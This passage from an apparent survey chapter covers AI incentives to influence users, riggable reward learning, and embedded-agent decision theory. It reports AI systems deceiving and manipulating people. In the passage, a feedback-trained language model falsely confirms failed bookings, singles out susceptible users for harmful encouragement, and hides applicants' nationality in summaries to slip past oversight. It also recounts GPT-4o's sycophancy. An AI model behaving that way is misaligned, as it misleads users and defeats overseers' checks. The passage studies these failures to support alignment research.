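| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward and takes 1 from the next, so a learner that maximises only its present reward should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation. Ordinary short-sighted learners passed the test.

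Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning. An outer process trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the rewards had not changed. A learner that switches to defection gets ½ for one round and −½ in every later round, while its cooperating rivals keep getting 0. The outer process therefore tends to select cooperators, even though each learner optimizes only its reward in the present round.

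Some learners failed even with selection after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also plays a part. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. A simple value-based learner with no outer process cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to make this possible.

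In a companion test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the first makes the second perfectly predictable at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first from 1 to just over 1.25 and lowers the later error on the second from 1 to 0. Ordinary learners predicted zero for both, while population-based training often produced learners that predicted more than 0.5 for the first.

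The recommender simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. A group of 20 recommenders became accurate sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive to change its users. The simulation assumes that exposure always increases interest, so it provides evidence about training methods but not about real readers.

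Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner in that copy. This nearly eliminated the failures in the two tests, although small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the recommender simulation, where the audiences in the different copies had come to differ. Each recommender kept meeting users who needed different recommendations, and swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes that population-based training caused.

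### Rewards that the agent can rig

Designers often have an agent learn its reward function from people because writing one down is hard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the agent pursues the reward while still learning it.

In their example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and treats the answer as settling which reward function is correct. The banker's function will give the child 10 and the doctor's only 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. What matters is how the parents' answers are related:

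- If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. The learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on the environment.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each career whomever it asks. The process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because its choice of parent decides the outcome whenever they disagree.

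Let P(h | π) be the probability of a complete history h under policy π, and let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might learn from that history, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if

Σₕ P(h | π) R̄(h)

is the same for every policy, starting from any point the agent might have reached.

An agent with a riggable process may accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from asking its father, even though asking the father scores higher under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process would lead to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable one never does.

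An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them because it can then earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

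Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them and went straight for the banker's money, although it could have predicted their answer. Until it asked, it gave each career a weight of one half, so collecting the money was worth 5 to it and collecting the doctor's stethoscope only 0.5.

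Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. However, the designers must decide a lot in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious drawback, since designers who discover that a controller has been drying up wells will want to modify it.

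### Preferences that the agent can change

An agent that can't rig what it learns about people may still be able to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ to the usual model to represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′) and the transition model T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change how the person judges later actions. The model can predict this change, but it doesn't determine whether the earlier or the later judgement should count.

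In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an assistant that adds up his ratings will convert him. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If the assistant persuades him to become one, he will dislike the life.

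Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Makes Derek a poet; keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
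| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Serves clickbait; can't learn useful long plans |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the version, and may choose the Derek who wants to be a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the agent | Makes Derek a poet; gives up on improving that development |
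| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Allows only inaction with Bob |

The first six can reward influence that the person would reject, and the last two avoid this but forbid much useful action. A tutor or a therapy chatbot, for example, is supposed to change people. Bob's numbers could also fit a coach who gets him to do exercise he hates at first and later values, and most people would then want the assistant to go ahead.

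These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences should count.

### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on conversations with simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the model's later replies higher if they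 had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users were not realistic in every setting, but a few susceptible users may be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful wishes. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

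Changes to training only partly helped. In the therapy setting, the model still learned the harmful behaviour when up to 75% of its training data came from safety datasets. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Companies have since reported milder versions of the problem with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and models trained too hard for hearts began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

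In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Small live tests had gone well, and OpenAI launched the update although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

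Agreeable replies may have got better ratings in both cases, so neither is evidence that a model planned to change its users. The pressure can also remain when companies train on a model of people's preferences instead of raw ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested one such model on replies that might disempower users, for instance by making a value judgement on their behalf. The model sometimes ranked these replies above better alternatives, though it favoured them less strongly than raw user feedback would suggest.

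### Shortening the horizon

An agent that optimises only its next reward has no incentive to influence its environment for the sake of later rewards. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon rules out plans that take many steps and leaves less time to recover an initial loss, such as Bob's −100. They also prove, for a simple class of problems, that an agent maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change a person if doing so raises the long-run average reward. But an agent with a short horizon also ignores delayed harm. Clickbait, for example, attracts users at first but erodes their trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

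Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of planning without rewarding the agent for its own long plans. At each step, the agent maximises

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges before seeing the result. The agent can therefore learn far-sighted behaviour, but only the kind that an overseer would approve of in advance.

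In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for valid tests, and again if its program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With *MONA*, the model got less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in the training data. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary, and *MONA* prevented this.

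The method rules out any good strategy that the overseer can't recognise beforehand. It also doesn't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery, and most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found arose in conversations of one or two steps. The overseer also has to judge actions without using their real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues judged each loan summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose misbehaviour is still fairly easy to detect.

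The way companies choose models may also undo the effect of training with a short horizon. A company that compares several versions on real users and releases the one they respond to best is doing by hand roughly what population-based training does. If the comparison lasts long enough for a model's influence on users to affect its score, the company may select for influence that training did not reward.

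### Knowing an effect without a reason to seek it

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes which consequences count, rather than the horizon. It calls part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Examples include people's political beliefs and a market price that the law forbids traders to manipulate.

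Let Z be the delicate part, and let ā be a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. The agent counts what its action does through the rest of the world, but calculates as if the action had no effect on Z. A side-effect penalty would give it a reason to keep Z unchanged, whereas this objective gives it no reason to push Z in any direction.

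For example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. The agent still tracks where the person actually is, so if they fall in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

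When Farquhar and colleagues applied this to the recommender simulation, users' interests changed more slowly and accuracy barely fell. But the interests still changed, as they did even with random recommendations. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

People's values may be less stable than this requires. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants used a language model to work out advice for someone facing a dilemma. The model supported their reasoning without promoting a view, but their value priorities still shifted temporarily towards personal concerns.

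The designers must also decide which part of the environment is delicate and choose a default for comparison. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure these path-specific effects, so the designers need a causal model or a simulation of how the delicate part would have developed. Nobody has a reliable model or simulation of how people's beliefs would develop over months of conversation.

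### Reasoning about influence or ignoring it

Carroll and colleagues think that designers should model influence openly, because systems that deal with people will change them whether or not anyone intends it. Several papers from 2026 agree that short-term approval is the wrong target. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that pursuing it puts users' thinking, relationships, emotional health and sense of agency at risk, and calls for long-horizon alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, adds that companies have commercial reasons to reward quick satisfaction and rarely measure anything later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking effects such as the loss of users' own skills and using them in training as constraints or rewards. OpenAI had earlier blamed sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy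 in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The argument for indifference is that the agent can gain by influencing any such measure. Bob would be perfectly satisfied in the long run. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over up to ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

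As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets a system model how it changes people's preferences, but limits the total change to a budget B and the change in any one step to δ_max. With B = 1 and δ_max = 0.1, a system would need at least ten steps to use up its budget, which leaves time for someone to notice. But the limits apply to good influence as well as bad, and someone has to measure how far a person's preferences have moved from what they would otherwise have been.

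The two positions are largely compatible. A recommender with a path-specific objective can accurately model how it changes its users, which answers Barnes and colleagues' complaint about unawareness, and still have no incentive to change them. Such an objective seems the better choice for a recommender, as long as its designers watch for accidental harm, which the agent has no incentive to prevent or repair. It wouldn't work for a tutor, whose objective has to depend on whether its pupils change, so the tutor's designers must decide which changes are improvements.

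## The agent as part of the world it models

A recommender that changes its users is still modelled as separate from its environment. It sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, but its planning model includes no event that alters how it chooses actions. Researchers call an agent modelled this way dualistic. But the computer that runs an irrigation pump may sit in the pump house, where it can flood or overheat and a technician can reprogram it. An embedded agent is one modelled as part of the environment it reasons about and acts on.

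In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller or screen, and she is smaller than her world. Because she is made of the same material as everything around her, she can reason about and alter herself, and other things can alter her too.

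### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant's formal example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as an ideal of general intelligence. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, AIXI takes the action

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

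- q is a computer program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum covers every program that turns the agent's actions a into exactly the observations o and rewards r in question. A program that contradicts the agent's past experience drops out.
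- The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. AIXI averages over what it might observe after each action and assumes that it will then choose the best next action.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If an action would yield a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer, its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. This is the same lookahead as in a POMDP, but the agent is uncertain about the whole environment, not just its current state.

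*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as optimal because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. No computer can run AIXI, but a program can approach its choices by calculating for longer and longer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents a version limited to programs of length l that run for time t per step. Its computation time is of the order t × 2^l, which is about 10^30 × t for programs of only 100 bits.

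AIXI depends on three assumptions about its place in the world. Its channels for acting and observing are fixed. It is larger than its world, since it considers every computable environment but is not computable itself. Nothing can overwrite its policy, which is why *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist". Each later maximum in the formula assumes that AIXI will still exist and choose well. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory.

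### Why "the effect of my action" is hard to define

A dualistic agent compares actions by feeding each one into its model as an input. For an embedded agent, its own action is one more event in the world, and the event follows from its program and its circumstances. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. It will take exactly one action, so an accurate enough description of the world gives every other action a probability of zero. If the agent tries to evaluate one of those actions, a, by conditioning on it, the result is

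P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a) = 0/0

which is undefined. A standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid this, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. If it knows its own program and inputs, it already knows what it will do.

A little randomness makes the fraction defined, but it can still give an action the wrong value. Suppose a robot gains 5 by going left and 10 by going right, and it goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which lowers its payoff by 100. Conditioning on going right implies that the robot was hit, so it values that path at 10 − 100 = −90. The robot therefore keeps going left, and because it does, going right remains evidence of damage.

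Intervening on the action, as causal decision theory recommends, avoids this false correlation. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone first has to identify "the action" among the transistors that produce it, which is harder if the agent runs on several machines. Cutting the action off from its causes can also discard a real effect. Suppose one action requires a long calculation that would overheat the agent's processor. A model that sets the action without including the calculation also omits the heat. Soares and Fallenstein think a more detailed causal model could probably include such effects, but they don't know how to build one in general.

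### The five-and-ten problem

An agent might avoid probabilities altogether and use logic to prove what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail even in a trivial choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. The world is a program, U, which pays whatever the agent takes:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent is a program, A, which can read both programs:

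```
A():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent looks certain to take the $10, since $5 isn't more than $10. But if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the system can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

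□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable and the agent searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
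5. So if P is provable, it is true. This follows from the two programs, and the agent's logical system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The mistake is to read "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as a statement about what the agent would get by taking the $10. Thinking for longer can't correct this, because P is true and the agent has no logical error or false belief to discover.

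Löb's original theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but a real search has one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of the theorem, which works once the limit is high enough. The same kind of circular proof is useful there. If a program cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, two copies of it playing each other will both find the proof and cooperate.

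Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for any proofs about its two options, shortest first, would take the $10 here, since the proofs of the actual payoffs are very short. If U were a more complicated program that paid the same amounts, those proofs would be longer and the agent might find the misleading proof first.

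In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when such an agent goes wrong. For each action, his agent goes through a list of possible payoffs, whose order it knows, and stores the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry in each list. For example, the agent takes the $5 note if the list for that note starts with 5 and the list for the $10 note starts with 0, but it takes the $10 if both lists start with 10.

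### Repairs and their costs

One repair, called "playing chicken with the universe", has the agent first check whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound logical system never proves anything false, so the agent never finds such a proof, and this blocks the misleading argument about the $10. Starting every list with the highest possible payoff works in much the same way, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees that his agents make the best choice whatever the true payoffs are.

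The drawback is that the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent able to edit its own program would keep the rule. His agents also need an oracle that tells them whether any given statement is provable, and no computer can do this for every statement. The rule is harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities. If such an agent resolves to take any action it assigns probability zero, that probability may only rise to an infinitesimal.

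Another repair is forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at times it can't predict. It can then learn from experience what the $10 note is worth. If it keeps taking the $5 at random 2% of the time, it averages $9.90 instead of $10. Exploration can do much more harm where mistakes are permanent. For example, a controller forced to try emptying the well could not undo the result.

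Exploration can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not predict the theft, and it may be profitable. But if the agent concludes that theft is profitable and makes it a habit, the interviewer will see this and not hire it. Value-based learners have the same trouble in Newcomb's problem.

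An agent can deal with such predictors by choosing a whole policy before it sees anything, as updateless decision theory recommends. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. Once she has drawn a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents, but she loses less on average with a policy of never showing her card.

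This approach doesn't remove the five-and-ten problem, and Benson-Tilsen's agents are a version of it. The approach also requires the agent to foresee, at the start, every situation it might face.

### A world too large to model

An embedded agent can't foresee everything, because it can't store a complete model of a world that contains it. A complete model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, in full detail. The agent might still know a short description of the world, such as the laws of physics and the starting conditions, but it would lack the computing power to work out most of what follows. This makes Bayes's rule hard to apply, because the agent can't update the probability of a hypothesis until it has worked out what that hypothesis predicts.

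The true world is therefore usually missing from the hypotheses the agent can use, so realizability fails. Bayesian updating still guarantees that if an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1,000, the probability it assigns to any sequence of observations, however long, is at least 1/1,000 of what that hypothesis assigns. The agent's predictions can't be much worse than those of its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still predict poorly.

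Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent becomes 98% sure that the coin favours heads when heads are ten ahead, and just as sure that it favours tails when tails are ten ahead. A fair coin will produce both leads again and again, so the agent keeps changing its mind, and it is wrong whenever it is confident. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent without realizability may also misjudge averages, hidden variables and what causes what.

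AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But the known proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, which are all computable. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable and so neither is a world that contains it.

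Sometimes no fixed prediction can be right, however large the agent is, because the prediction changes the outcome. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else. Reflective oracles, an idealised kind of computer, avoid such contradictions by answering at random. Infra-Bayesian agents respond to missing hypotheses by planning for the worst case in a set of hypotheses.

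### Formal models of embedded agents

Orseau and Ring replace the exchange of actions and observations with a single sequence. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, including its program and memory. The value of a history is

V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) [ γ_t u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t) ]

where ρ gives the probability of each possible next version of the agent, u is the utility, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The environment runs the agent's program, so ρ covers the agent's thinking, accidents to its hardware and edits by other people. The formula contains no maximum over actions. The only choice is the one a designer makes at the start, when picking the initial program π_1 with the highest value from all programs of up to l bits.

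Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent is a patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch may be one that learns to avoid them.

This model includes nearly every effect that the dualistic picture omits, but it does so by leaving the hard part to the designer. Demski and Garrabrant object that the designer still stands outside the world and compares agents, which Emmy can't do. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects that there is no method for calculating ρ, which Orseau and Ring themselves say we know too little about. Hibbard proposes instead that an agent learn a model of its own past evaluations, so that it can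 estimate what more computing power would be worth.

An agent that treats its future self as part of the environment also has to decide how far to trust that self. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem. Suppose a dam needs repairing and any day will do. An agent that trusts its later self to do the repair can put it off today and reason the same way tomorrow, so the dam never gets repaired. Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent for the agent to instead trust its later self on the grounds that the later self reasons as reliably as it does now.

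*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the smallest model that predicts an agent's actions and observations together, as one process with no inputs. This suits an embedded agent, but it brings back the zero-probability problem. A model of what the agent will do and see doesn't on its own determine what would follow from an action the agent never takes.

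*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) takes a more practical approach and only partly embeds the agent. An agent consists of sensors, actions and a "brain", which is its learning algorithm. The transition function takes the state, the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and new agents. It can therefore add a camera, remove an action, rewrite a brain or delete an agent.

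In one test, an agent earns a reward each time it reaches a goal on a small grid. One square contains whisky, which makes the agent act at random 90% of the time from then on. An ordinary value-based learner cannot learn to avoid it. Miles's algorithm makes a copy of the agent, has the copy drink, and tracks its reward for 1,000 steps. The agent drinks only if the copy earns more than the agent had been earning. This usually worked, but in one run the copy happened to do well, so the agent drank too.

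When Miles added a square of coffee that undid the whisky's effect, the ordinary learner found the coffee and then avoided the whisky. It did not learn to avoid soap, because soap erased everything it had learned, including anything about soap. The copying agent avoided the soap because the soap erased only the copy's memory. In a second environment, where agents sorted files, an ordinary learner that could run unknown programs ran one that removed its ability to sort, and it earned nothing. The copying agent ran only the program that let it sort faster.

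The copying agent's task was made easier by its sensors, which showed which actions would modify it and how much reward its copy was getting. The test would also not detect a modification that caused harm only after the 1,000 steps. Miles's agents are still partly dualistic, because they receive rewards through a channel that nothing in the world can tamper with.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, define the environment first and then the agent as part of it. The environment can run any algorithm, and each small part of it changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite region that the environment simulates, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. The agent's capacity can't exceed the size of this internal state,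 so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

They propose that such an agent should seek "interactivity", which is

K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future inputs and outputs. The program is given nothing in the first term and the agent's past in the second. If the future is 1,000 zeros, both terms are small and the difference is near 0. If it is 1,000 fresh coin tosses, both terms are about 1,000 and the difference is again near 0. If the agent repeats 1,000 coin tosses from its past, the difference is close to 1,000, but the agent has to remember them all, so high interactivity requires capacity. The main theorem is that an agent seeking a practical version of interactivity is limited by its finite capacity and, if it ever stops learning, does worse than it could.

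In the practical version, the agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is the error of a frozen predictor minus the error of one that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on agents that observed only their own actions. An agent with a deep linear network kept its score up by producing slowly changing waves that only the learning predictor could follow. The score rose a lot with the network's depth and a little with its width. An agent with a standard nonlinear network collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

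The need to keep learning in the theorem comes largely from the choice of objective, because an agent whose predictor stops learning scores exactly zero by definition. An embedded agent with another goal, such as keeping a room warm, might do well with a fixed policy. The experiment has no outside world, so it tests learning algorithms but not how an agent copes with an environment.

### Whether the dualistic picture is a harmless idealisation

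A defender of the dualistic picture can reply that Emmy's problems rarely matter in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues give this some support by proving that if everything that can affect the agent's internal state over some period passes through its input cells, the embedded agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting in a POMDP. The dualistic picture then accurately describes part of the world. A chess program or game-playing agent on a well-protected computer very nearly meets this condition.

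In a related result on self-modification, Hibbard proves that an agent never chooses to change how it makes decisions if the environment can affect the agent only through its observations, and the agent has unlimited computing power and changes itself only for a definite gain. Such an agent therefore loses nothing by treating its own policy as fixed.

The picture can also be extended to cover damage to the agent. Suppose an irrigation controller can gain 10 units now with a command that also scrambles its program. An intact controller would earn another 100 units later, and a scrambled one only 20. The usual value equation assumes that the agent will choose well at every later step, so it gives the command a value of 10 + 100 = 110 and holding back a value of 100. The correct values are 10 + 20 = 30 for the command and 100 for holding back. The designer can fix this by adding a "scrambled"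 state in which T replaces whatever the controller chooses with a random action. The same method would work for the example of Miles's whisky.

The five-and-ten problem also doesn't affect a controller of this kind, because its model treats the action as a free input rather than something to deduce. Demski and Garrabrant take the example to show that nobody can yet explain what an agent is doing when it considers an action it won't take. They say they aren't predicting that future machines will struggle to take the $10.

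The idealisation is much less safe for an agent that can edit its own program, that shares a world with copies of itself, or whose calculations use up time and energy that its task needs. The designer can patch the model in each case, but only for effects that someone has thought of. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that produced a steady oscillation. Instead, the algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board would not have included those signals, and no designer would have listed them among the agent's observations.
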